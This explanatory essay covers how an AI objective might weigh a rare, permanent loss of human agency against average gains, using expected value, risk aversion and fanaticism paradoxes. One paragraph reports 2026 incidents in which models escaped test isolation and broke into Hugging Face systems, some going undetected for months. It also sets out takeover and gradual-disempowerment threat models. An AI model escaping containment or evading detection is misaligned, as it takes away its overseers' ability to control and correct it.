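# How an AI objective should weigh rare total loss of human agency against average gains

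## What is being weighed, and on what scale?

An AI system's objective is the criterion it uses to rank possible actions. Designers may write the objective as a formula or train it into the system from examples. Most objectives favour actions that do well on average. But some of those actions also carry a small chance of a result from which nobody could recover, and the designer has to decide how much average benefit, if any, is worth that chance.

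Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, offers several rules for weighing rare losses against average gains. A decision maker can average all the possible results (expected value), subtract from that average a penalty for how widely the results vary (a variance penalty), average only the worst few per cent of cases (conditional value at risk, or CVaR), or compare options by their single worst result (maximin). People mostly apply these rules to money, harvests and machinery, where they can try again after a loss. The rules are harder to rely on when the bad result is that humans permanently lose the ability to direct their own future.

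### What counts as collapse

Collapse here means a total and permanent loss of human agency, after which people can no longer steer, correct or reverse what happens to them. A government losing control of its power grid for a month would not count, because that loss is partial and temporary.

Extinction entails collapse, because no one is left to exercise agency, but collapse can happen without extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction from permanent human disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over civilisation's course and any realistic means of regaining it. On this account, permanently disempowered people could still be alive and even prosperous, which would be collapse without extinction. The paper also describes an "irreversible civilizational collapse", which differs from collapse in the sense used here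 because a band of survivors might still run its own affairs.

"Loss of control" is the more common phrase in AI policy, and it covers much more. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, apply it to scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that wording and bases its plan for handling incidents on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". Only cases where regaining control is impossible can be collapse. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), sets a lower bar. It applies when people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, even though they might well regain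 it.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) sorts loss-of-control events by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. A "deviation" does some damage and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control, such as extinction, is maximally severe and permanent. The playbook excludes human disempowerment, so its chart has no place for a world where people survive but are permanently powerless.

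The known incidents of 2026 were limited departures from human control rather than a collapse of it. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes models that got around their isolation during security tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Staff then detected the activity, began stopping the runs and quarantined the main model's weights. Anthropic judged that four break-ins by its Claude models were serious but narrow in scope, and that the models did not try to evade oversight. Detection can be slow, however. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI took months to discover two further cases that it rated "critical".

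Human agency could also collapse gradually, without a break-in or a seizure of power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people largely because they need people. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and firms need workers and customers. If AI systems fill those roles more cheaply, elections and consumer choice may survive but lose the force that this dependence gave them. The closest existing parallel they give is the rentier state, which lives on oil revenue and so can be less responsive to its citizens. The pressures also reinforce one another, because firms that grow rich by replacing workers can spend the money on shaping law and public opinion. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a similar drift as passive loss of control, in which people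 hand important decisions to AI systems under competitive pressure or because they trust the systems' judgement.

Gradual disempowerment is therefore a process that can lead to collapse. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, where people stay rich in absolute terms but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, where they struggle to meet basic needs. Either could stop short of collapse if people could still regain their agency. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly count a gradual loss of agency as existential only once it is permanent and no realistic means of restoring it remains. Whether the process would go that far is open to dispute. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress.

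If humans lose their agency gradually, there may be no particular day on which it is lost, and output and living standards could rise the whole time. An objective that measured only wealth or comfort would score this as a success, which is one reason to build a measure of human power into the objective itself.

### Why permanence changes the problem

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, divides risks into endurable and terminal ones. He classes even a Nazi-style regime lasting a decade as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover from it. A terminal outcome either annihilates its victims or cripples them irreversibly, and he counts both death and a lifetime prison sentence as terminal for a single person. He defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential", so a collapse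 with survivors can qualify.

Ordinary safety work relies on recovery. After an aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause and the next design is better. Bostrom argues that human attitudes to risk developed through this kind of trial and error, with dangerous animals, car accidents and epidemics, and that it has given people no practised way of managing a hazard that allows no recovery after it first occurs.

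Permanence also makes the loss bigger than it first appears. Suppose an AI's objective gives too little weight to privacy. People can find and fix the fault as long as they keep their agency, but after collapse it stays, along with every other fault that nobody had yet found. The loss therefore includes all the corrections that people would have made later. Since collapse has never happened, any estimate of its probability has to come from models and argument rather than past cases.

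Permanence is a strong claim, and Sienicki and Sienicki insist that it needs its own evidence. Someone who predicts a permanent endpoint has to explain why intervention would fail and why recovery would fail afterwards, and showing that AI could cause severe disruption doesn't explain either.

### Options, outcomes and averages

An option is something the system could do, and an outcome is one way things might turn out if the system does it. The objective assigns each outcome a number called its value, which is higher for better outcomes. An outcome's probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely it is, and the probabilities of all an option's outcomes add up to 1.

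The expected value of an option is the average of its outcomes' values, each weighted by its probability:

expected value = (probability 1 × value 1) + (probability 2 × value 2) + …

A coin toss that pays 10 for heads and nothing for tails has an expected value of 5, although no toss ever pays 5.

In this example, collapse scores 0, today's position scores 100, and an AI system has three options. Hold keeps things as they are. Cautious brings a modest improvement with a 0.1% chance of collapse. Bold brings a large improvement with a 2% chance of collapse.

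| Option | Value if all goes well | Probability of collapse (value 0) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Cautious | 110 | 0.001 | 0.999 × 110 = 109.89 |
| Bold | 150 | 0.02 | 0.98 × 150 = 147 |

The numbers are made up, because nobody has measured the value of today's world or the odds of losing it. We will apply each decision rule to these same three options, so any disagreement in the results comes from the rules themselves.

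As with the coin, the averages describe results that never occur. Choosing Bold leads to either 150 or collapse, never to its average of 147. If a thousand separate worlds each chose Bold once, about twenty would collapse, compared with about one if they each chose Cautious.

The table also treats the probabilities as known. Decision theorists call this situation known risk. When someone rolls a fair die, for example, the result is uncertain but the chance of a six is not. Under model uncertainty, the decision maker does not know which description of the world is correct, and so does not know which probabilities to use, as with a die that may be loaded. If Bold's chance of collapse is 1% under one credible model and 10% under another, its expected value is 148.5 under the first and 135 under the second, and the formula for expected value does not determine which model to believe.

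Before the first atomic test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, so the objective chance was always zero. Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk at the time, because people can only decide using the best estimate they have. The probability of collapse from AI is much more like that estimate than like the known odds of a die roll, and informed people disagree widely about it.

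### What the zero stands for

Giving collapse a score of 0 is partly arbitrary, since adding 1,000 to every outcome would leave the ranking of the averages unchanged. But the ranking does depend on how far collapse lies below today compared with how far success lies above it. On the scale used here, Bold's success gains 50 points and collapse loses 100. This assumes that losing all human agency is only twice as bad as Bold's success is good. If collapse scored −10,000 and nothing else changed, Bold's expected value would fall to −53 and Cautious's to 99.89, just below Hold's, and the same rule would favour doing nothing.

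*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) takes up a problem closely related to where the bottom of the scale should be. Theorists often measure an AI's performance by how far it falls short of the best possible, though an AI can fall well short and still do a lot of good. Others compare it with the worst possible, which is what a capable and malicious agent would bring about. Marklund and colleagues think this comparison misses the usual worry about AI, which is that a system pursuing a somewhat wrong goal will do damage as a by-product, much as people who clear a rainforest harm the animals in it without setting out to.

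They propose two other reference points. One is baseline value, the value of the future if no agent is deployed. Any outcome below it is detrimental, but not necessarily a catastrophe. In their example, a robot that knocks over a vase leaves the world slightly worse than it would have been without the robot, though nobody would call a broken vase a catastrophe.

To give a sense of degree, they add orthogonal value, the value of a trajectory (a sequence of states of the world over time) that has nothing to do with what people want. Formally, the trajectory is statistically independent of human preferences and comes from the simplest possible probability distribution, the one that the shortest computer program can describe. In their example, someone has spent a long time building a city in Minecraft, a game in which players build things out of blocks. If a program then filled every cell of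 the game world with a random block, the city would be gone, but the result would almost certainly not be the city the designer most detests, such as one where every building looks like a giant spider. Orthogonal value is what remains once the benefits of past and future human effort have disappeared, and it is still well above the worst case.

Performance V then counts as catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

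V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value).

If the baseline is 100 and orthogonal value is 0, a broken vase that lowers V to 99.9 is catastrophic to degree 0.001. A fall to 40 is catastrophic to degree 0.6, and a fall to 0 to degree 1.

The running example uses a simplified version of this layout. Baseline value includes the improvements people would go on to make without the AI. Marklund and colleagues work out a toy case on a 48-by-48 grid in which orthogonal value is 0 and baseline value is about 7.8. Roughly 4.1 of that comes from the good position people have already reached and 3.7 from the progress they would go on to make, so nearly half of what an AI could destroy in this case does not exist yet. A score of 100 for "today's position" therefore includes that future progress.

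In this framework, the value of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards at each step, discounted by a constant factor per step, which is 0.9 in the grid example. If the reward is the same at every step, all the steps after the fiftieth together contribute about half of one per cent of the total, so a permanent loss would score almost the same as a loss lasting fifty steps. A designer who wants permanence to count has to set the factor very close to 1.

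The value of collapse can also differ from orthogonal value. People who are comfortable but powerless live in a world that still satisfies many of their preferences, so its value could be well above orthogonal. Scoring it 0 is a moral judgement that comfort without agency adds no value. Someone who fears that collapse would bring lasting suffering would score it below 0, with the effect on Bold and Cautious already described. Marklund and colleagues call part of this problem specification uncertainty. People could in principle spell out their own preferences, but a designer with limited time has to guess what the full statement would contain, and the values 0, 100 and 150 are guesses of this kind.

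The definition applies to expected performance, before the outcome is known. Bold's expected value of 147 is above the baseline of 100, so by this test choosing Bold is not catastrophic to any degree. Bold fails one time in fifty and scores 0, and that outcome taken by itself is catastrophic to degree 1.

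## What does maximising expected value recommend?

With collapse scored at 0, Bold has the highest expected value of the three options, and it would still beat Hold if collapse were far more likely. If p is Bold's chance of collapse, its expected value is (1 − p) × 150, which stays above Hold's 100 until p reaches one third. On these scores, a system that maximises expected value would accept almost a one-in-three chance of ending human agency in return for a 50% improvement.

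That looks reckless, and most of the recklessness comes from the 0, which puts collapse only 100 points below today.

### How bad does collapse have to be?

Suppose collapse scores −L instead of 0, and leave everything else alone. The expected values become:

- Hold: 100
- Cautious: 0.999 × 110 − 0.001 × L = 109.89 − 0.001L
- Bold: 0.98 × 150 − 0.02 × L = 147 − 0.02L

Bold beats Cautious when 147 − 0.02L > 109.89 − 0.001L. Rearranging gives 37.11 > 0.019L, so L must be below about 1,953. Cautious beats Hold when 109.89 − 0.001L > 100, so L must be below 9,890.

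| Size of L | Best option |
|---|---|
| Below about 1,953 | Bold |
| Between about 1,953 and 9,890 | Cautious |
| Above 9,890 | Hold |

At the upper break-even point, collapse is 9,990 points worse than today, a loss 999 times the 10 points that Cautious gains if it succeeds. Under Cautious, success is also 999 times as likely as collapse. In general, a gamble breaks even with standing still when the ratio of loss to gain equals the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure.

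Expected value can therefore be as cautious as the designer likes. Two designers could agree on every probability, both maximise expected value, and still choose Bold and Hold, because one sets L at 1,000 and the other at 10,000. Their whole dispute is about L, and the formula doesn't supply it. (Nor can L simply grow without limit, because ever smaller chances of collapse would then dominate every decision.)

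A large L favours Hold only if Hold is safer than the alternatives. In the example, Hold carries no risk. If doing nothing had the same 0.1% chance of collapse as Cautious, Cautious would beat Hold at every value of L, because both would have the same expected loss from collapse and Cautious would still offer the larger gain. Bold would still rank first for L below about 1,953, and Cautious above that.

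### From values to utilities

Expected utility is the same average, taken after a utility function has converted each outcome's value into a measure of how much it matters. Its main justification is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, proved in the 1940s. They showed that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet four conditions, or axioms, chooses as if maximising the average of some utility function. In plain words, the axioms are:

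- Completeness: given any two options, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, whatever C is, and the same goes for any other odds.

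For collapse, the continuity axiom matters just as much as independence, which critics attack most. A designer who would refuse even the smallest chance of collapse, whatever the gain, violates continuity, and no finite L can represent that attitude.

For everyone else, continuity provides a way to measure L. Suppose someone considers today's position exactly as good as a gamble with a 999-in-1,000 chance of Bold's success and a 1-in-1,000 chance of collapse. If today scores 100 and Bold's success scores 150, collapse must score −49,850 to make the two options equal. That person should choose Hold. The theorem requires them to use the same value for collapse in other choices, but it doesn't show whether that value is sensible.

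Maximising expected utility can also favour caution when gains have diminishing returns. People usually get less from each extra unit of a good thing, as when a second car adds less than the first. A utility function with diminishing returns is concave, meaning that its curve flattens as value rises. Suppose that today still has a utility of 100 and collapse 0, but Cautious's success counts for only 101 and Bold's for 102. Bold's expected utility is then 0.98 × 102 = 99.96, slightly below Hold's 100, while Cautious has the highest, at 100.90. Collapse is no worse than before, but the smaller gains affect the ranking in the same way as a larger L.

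### Growth against extinction

How much diminishing returns matter depends on the shape of the curve, which economists have estimated for consumption. Jones (2023) used these estimates in *The A.I. Dilemma* to ask how long a society should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone.

In the simpler of two models, AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate g and brings a risk of extinction δ per year. After T years of use, consumption has risen from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). To keep the mathematics short, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once and that survivors enjoy the new level of consumption for ever. Death has a utility of 0. The planner chooses T to maximise

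expected utility = e^(−δT) × u(c).

Running the AI slightly longer puts the whole of u(c) at risk, at a cost of δ × u(c). It also raises consumption, which is worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. The planner should stop when the cost catches up with the benefit:

v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)).

The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and consumption per person is around $40,000. Population size and the discount rate do not affect the comparison, because they multiply the loss and the gain equally.

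As people get richer, v(c) rises, because a year of life becomes more enjoyable while extra money matters less. How fast it rises depends on the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, which measures how quickly the utility curve flattens. With γ = 1, utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, without limit. With γ = 2, utility has a ceiling, and each doubling halves the remaining distance to it. With γ = 3, each doubling removes three quarters of that distance.

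Jones sets growth at 10% a year, about five times the historical American rate, and tries two levels of annual risk.

| Risk aversion γ | Years of use at 1% annual risk | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk accepted | Years of use at 2% annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% | 0 |

At 1% annual risk, g/δ is 10, so the planner runs the AI until v(c), the value of a year of life, rises from 6 to 10. With logarithmic utility, this takes 40 years. At 2% annual risk, g/δ is 5, which v(c) already exceeds, so the planner stops at once whatever the value of γ.

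The switch comes at an annual risk of about 1.7% (10% divided by 6), and nobody can estimate the risk from AI that finely. Jones made up the 1% and 2% figures for illustration. Oddly, under logarithmic utility, the formula also leads the planner to accept more total risk when the AI is safer. At an annual risk of 0.5%, the planner would run the AI for 140 years and accept a 50% chance of extinction. With γ = 2, the total risk never rises above about 5.4%, however small the annual risk.

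The acceptable risk also varies with wealth. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of 2.5 and would accept an annual risk of up to 4%, while someone who consumes twice the average would accept only up to about 0.8%.

If the values in the running example stood for consumption, with 100 as Jones's starting point, the γ = 2 curve would lower the chance of collapse below which Bold beats Hold from 33% to about 5%. Bold's actual chance of collapse, 2%, is under that limit, and Bold would still rank first. Ordinary diminishing returns make the rule much more careful, but it can still accept a risk of this size.

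### Why longer lives change the answer

The second model replaces the annual risk with a one-off risk of extinction when society adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Jones calculates the highest risk at which adopting the AI still raises expected utility.

| Risk aversion γ | Growth rises to 10% | Consumption becomes infinite at once | Growth rises to 10% and the death rate halves |
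|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite consumption adds little utility for a planner with γ = 2, because utility has a ceiling. Today's utility is 6 in Jones's units and the ceiling is 7, so even unlimited wealth could justify a risk of at most one in seven. Ordinary growth would deliver part of that gain anyway, which lowers the limit to 7.1%. With γ at 1 or below there is no ceiling, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction, which Jones finds unappealing.

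The ceiling does not apply to gains from longer lives. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. After discounting, this raises the value of the future by about a third, so a planner could lose a quarter of that larger value and be no worse off. Jones describes lower mortality and extinction risk as being "in the same units", since both change how much life people can expect, whereas each increase in consumption adds less value than the last.

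Caring more about the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lives stay the same length, because more future is at stake. If the death rate also halves, lowering the discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because future generations would live longer too. For example, without discounting, if the same number of people are born each year and all live twice as long, the total amount of life doubles, and a planner who simply adds up welfare would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction to get it.

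All of these figures use extinction as an imperfect proxy for collapse, because Jones's formula would count a collapse with prosperous survivors as a success. A designer who cares about agency would have to add a separate term for it, and there are no market estimates of its value as there are for a year of life.

Another limit of the model that Jones points out is that the planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces the same odds in both cases. Many people think the first is worse, and a planner who agreed would accept less risk. For collapse the difference is fundamental, because the 90% who survive in the second case could still run their own affairs.

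### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

The most permissive result in this literature also depends on life extension. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers when people should launch an AI far more capable than humans, given that the launch might kill everyone. He compares the decision to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die eventually and about 170,000 people die each day.

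The simplest version is a choice between launching immediately and never launching. Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. Without superintelligence, they have an average of 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine holds everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everybody dies at once. With a chance of failure x, launching raises life expectancy when

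(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. The limit rises to 99.7% if life after the launch is also ten times as good, as the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show, and falls to 33.3% if success adds only 20 years. That last figure matches Bold's limit when collapse scores 0, because 60 years against 40 is the same ratio as 150 against 100.

On the running example's scale, with today at 100 and death at 0, a life of 1,400 years scores 3,500. The 97% therefore comes from combining a huge gain with an L of zero. It also depends on valuing each extra year as much as the last, an assumption Bostrom relaxes. He notes that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying now.

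Bostrom models this reluctance with γ = 0.26, a typical figure from health economics. This gives a gentle curve, which would lower the limit only from 97% to about 93% if applied to the 40 and 1,400 years of the simplest model. Jones's curves are more cautious, with γ at 2 or 3 and a ceiling, but they apply to consumption, while Bostrom's applies to years of life. Much of the difference between their results comes from whether extra years lose their value as quickly as extra money does.

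Bostrom considers a "full cup" view, on which dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. He accepts that this view would justify delaying superintelligence much longer, but he rejects it because he thinks people undervalue extra years. They associate old age with illness and loneliness, which he thinks successful superintelligence could remove.

Most of the paper is about delay, since safety research could lower the risk while people wait. But people also go on dying during the wait. The following results assume that safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year.

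| Assumptions | Best delay if the risk today is 5% | If 20% | If 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years discounted at 3% a year | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Discounted, and life after launch twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years |
| The same, with γ = 0.26 | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Concave utility lengthens the wait by a year or two in the last two columns. With it, people in the model who start from a 50% risk are still willing to launch when the risk has fallen to about 21%, compared with about 25% without it.

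More elaborate versions assume that safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. In these versions, the best policy is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely. Bostrom says none of this supports a particular policy by itself, partly because a badly run pause could do harm.

In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) had earlier weighed AI risk against the background risk of other catastrophes from the perspective of humanity as a whole, and was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be rational to accept. Binder added that selfish actors who want to survive should accept more risk than this, and Bostrom's person-affecting figures show how much more that could be.

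### The objections to Bostrom's figures

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström first objects that Bostrom's new paper leaves future generations for later study. Bostrom's earlier work, including his definition of existential risk, gave great weight to the future of humanity. Häggström calls the passage announcing this restriction "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions as mere calculations.

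He also objects that the paper measures people's well-being and mostly ignores their preferences. He expects that most ordinary people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. And he thinks nobody should take such a gamble without informed consent, which he proposes should mean the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent.

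Bostrom answered similar complaints from other readers in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He wrote that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, but he thinks it may be part of a more plausible view and is worth studying separately for that reason. He also argued that governments in practice come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving all possible future people equally. When a reader complained that the surgery comparison ignores what the patient wants, he replied that patients make the final decision and can still use an analysis of the trade-offs.

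This reply is a fair defence of the exercise, but it means the 97% figure can't be used as a guide to what anyone should do. The figure depends heavily on the value of future generations, which the person-affecting view leaves out. If today is still valued at 100 and success at 3,500, but losing all future generations puts extinction at −1,000,000, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to about 0.3%. Future people might also gain from a successful launch, and Jones's results for longer lives show that this could raise the limit again considerably.

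## Can tiny probabilities of vast outcomes be handled sensibly?

Expected value theory puts no limit on how good or bad an outcome can be. A large enough possible gain can therefore outweigh almost any risk of collapse, and even a tiny risk of collapse can outweigh any gain if the collapse would be bad enough. Philosophers have looked for a rule that avoids both results, but every candidate so far has a serious drawback.

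### The deathbed tickets

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years, which works with probability 0.999. The next ticket is worth 100 years and works with probability 0.999², or about 0.998. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, so each one looks worthwhile. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

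Cautious offers a gain of 10 over today with a 0.999 chance of keeping human agency, so it is the first step on a ladder of the same kind. Suppose an AI system could take more steps, each multiplying the gain by 10 and the chance of keeping agency by 0.999.

| Steps taken | Gain over today if all goes well | Chance of keeping agency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cautious) | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10^100 | 90% |
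| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 10^5,000 | 0.7% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

With collapse scored at 0, every step raises the expected value, so a system that maximises it would always take the next step. Giving collapse a lower score only delays the point at which climbing beats Hold. If collapse scores −10,000, Hold beats Cautious, but the second step has an expected value of about 180 and beats Hold. If collapse scores minus one trillion, the eleventh step is the first to beat Hold.

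### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for ranking gambles has at least one of three properties:

- Recklessness: for any sure gain, however good, and any probability, however tiny, there is some larger gain that is better to have at that probability.
- Timidity: for some gain, even a slight drop in its probability is so serious that no increase in its size could make up for it. This holds however strictly one defines "slight".
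- Non-transitivity: the theory breaks the transitivity axiom of expected utility theory.

The proof follows the devil's trades, starting with a sure gain. If a theory is not timid, a large enough increase in the gain makes up for a slight drop in probability and produces a better gamble. This step can be repeated until the probability is as small as anyone likes. If the theory is also transitive, it must rank the last gamble above the sure gain, which makes it reckless. The proof does not rely on expected value, so switching to another rule does not avoid the conclusion.

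A designer who writes an objective as a formula can hardly reject transitivity, because if each option gets a single score, ranking the options by score is automatically transitive. The designer must then choose between recklessness and timidity.

Expected value theory is reckless exactly when value has no upper limit, because it prefers a gain with probability p to a sure thing whenever the gain is more than 1/p times as valuable. Diminishing returns prevent this only if they put a ceiling on value. Suppose utility rises by 1 each time the gain grows tenfold, and collapse counts as 0. If each tenfold step carries a 0.1% chance of collapse, the expected utility of taking n steps is n × 0.999^n, which peaks at about n = 1,000. The system would stop there, having accepted a 63% chance of collapse. It would go further if the gain grew by a larger factor at each successive step.

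Kosonen (2022) points out in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that a very high ceiling is little better in practice than none. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) quotes Bostrom's estimate that our local supercluster of galaxies could contain 10^23 people. If success were worth 10^23 points and collapse scored 0, an expected value maximiser would give up Hold for a chance of success just above one in 10^21.

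### When the loss has no limit

The same problem arises for losses if L can grow without limit. An option with Cautious's gain of 10 and only a one-in-a-million chance of collapse loses to Hold once L exceeds about 10 million.

If L is infinite, every option with any chance of collapse has an expected value of minus infinity. Hold is the best option if it has no chance of collapse. But if Hold carries even a one-in-a-trillion risk, all three options score the same, and the rule ranks Cautious no higher than an option with a 99% chance of collapse.

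A designer could repair this by ranking options first by their probability of collapse and using other benefits only to break ties. Any reduction in that probability, however small, would then outrank every other benefit. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a future civilisation that has to divide its resources between building a utopia and researching infinite payoffs, which are in fact impossible. If its people care above all about the chance of an infinite payoff, they will probably spend nearly everything on the research unless they are completely certain it will fail. An AI system that treated collapse as infinitely bad could likewise spend nearly everything on removing the last small risk of collapse.

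### Two older versions of the problem

The St Petersburg game, which Nicolaus Bernoulli devised in the eighteenth century, illustrates the difficulty. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each prize is twice as large as the one before and half as likely, so each adds 1 to the expected value, and the total is infinite. An expected value maximiser would pay any finite price to play, although half of all games pay only 2.

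Beckstead and Thomas also point out that the game is better than every prize it can give, so a player would always swap the winnings for a fresh game. They show that any reckless theory allows a gamble like this, including theories that reject expected utility.

In Bostrom's 2009 version of Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks Pascal for ten livres and promises in return to use magic to give him a thousand quadrillion happy days. Pascal is nearly certain that this is a lie. But if he thinks there is some chance that the stranger can deliver any finite reward, however large, the stranger can raise the promise until paying has a higher expected value than refusing.

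An AI system with such an objective would have a security problem, since anyone who could make a claim to it could manipulate it by claiming large enough stakes. In *Bounding the Long Tail*, Razdan treats Pascal's mugging as this kind of weakness and recommends that AI agents have bounded utility and ignore probabilities below a cutoff.

### The dismal theorem

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman, writing about climate change, argued that ordinary scientific uncertainty can produce the same problem as the devil and mugger thought experiments. He called his result the dismal theorem.

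The answer depends on how quickly probabilities shrink as outcomes become more extreme. In a distribution with a fat tail, they shrink slowly. Suppose a loss of 10 has a probability of 0.1, a loss of 100 has a probability of 0.01, and so on. Each possible loss adds 1 to the expected loss, which is therefore infinite, like the expected payoff in the St Petersburg game. With a thin tail, such as that of a bell curve, extreme losses become rare so quickly that the expected loss usually stays finite.

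Weitzman argued that limited data make fat tails hard to avoid. Even if a bell curve correctly describes some quantity, scientists have to estimate its width from a finite number of observations. Once they allow for the chance that the curve is much wider than it looks, their forecast has fat tails. He combined this with a standard utility function, in which the value of an extra unit of consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. One more guaranteed unit of future consumption then has infinite expected value, and people today should give up almost anything to provide it. An analyst can get a finite answer by setting a limit on how bad outcomes can get, but the answer then depends heavily on that limit.

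William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only in special cases, where the tail is fat enough and utility behaves in this extreme way near zero consumption. He found the second condition implausible, since it implies that society would pay any amount to remove a vanishingly small chance of ruin. Antony Millner later concluded that Weitzman's result could be extended to survive objections to the fat tail, but that the objection to the utility function was sound. He thought this left an ethical question about how a society should value a catastrophe, and suggested that counting changes in population as well as consumption could help avoid the infinite result.

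A finite L sets the lower bound that Weitzman's model lacks. The expected loss from collapse can't exceed the probability of collapse times the difference between today's value and −L, however little anyone knows about that probability. So to address the dismal theorem, the designer still has to choose L.

### Putting a ceiling on value

A one-in-a-million risk of collapse is a useful test of the proposed solutions. The online essay *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees with the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that wearing a seatbelt, an everyday precaution against a very small risk, is not fanatical. But it denies that this example justifies arbitrary sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of a huge payoff.

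Under expected value theory with a finite L, a one-in-a-million risk of collapse is worth taking if the gain is more than about (100 + L) / 1,000,000. That threshold is 0.0001 points if collapse scores 0 and about 0.01 points if it scores −10,000. A designer who uses the second score would therefore refuse Cautious but still take the one-in-a-million risk for about a thousandth of Cautious's gain.

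Bounded utility keeps this arithmetic but puts a ceiling on utility, which limits the acceptable risk however large the gain, as it did in Jones's model. If today has a utility of 100, collapse has 0 and the ceiling is C, the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 100/C, or about 1% if C is 101. A one-in-a-million risk is still acceptable for a gain of more than 0.0001, unless today's utility is already within 0.0001 of the ceiling, which makes a large enough gain impossible.

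This gets the system off the ladder but makes the theory timid. In Beckstead and Thomas's coin-toss example, option A gives 10^10 years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Option B gives 10^80 years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10^10 years is close enough to the ceiling, A is better, because the extra second of misery outweighs 70 further orders of magnitude of happy life.

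The ceiling also makes decisions depend on events that nobody can now affect. If utility covers everything of value that ever happens, a better past brings the world closer to the ceiling, so every present gain counts for less. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, objects that someone choosing between two policies today might first have to research how well life went in ancient Egypt. A designer could avoid this by applying the ceiling only to what the AI system changes. However, Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that we should care about how things turn out, not about the difference we make.

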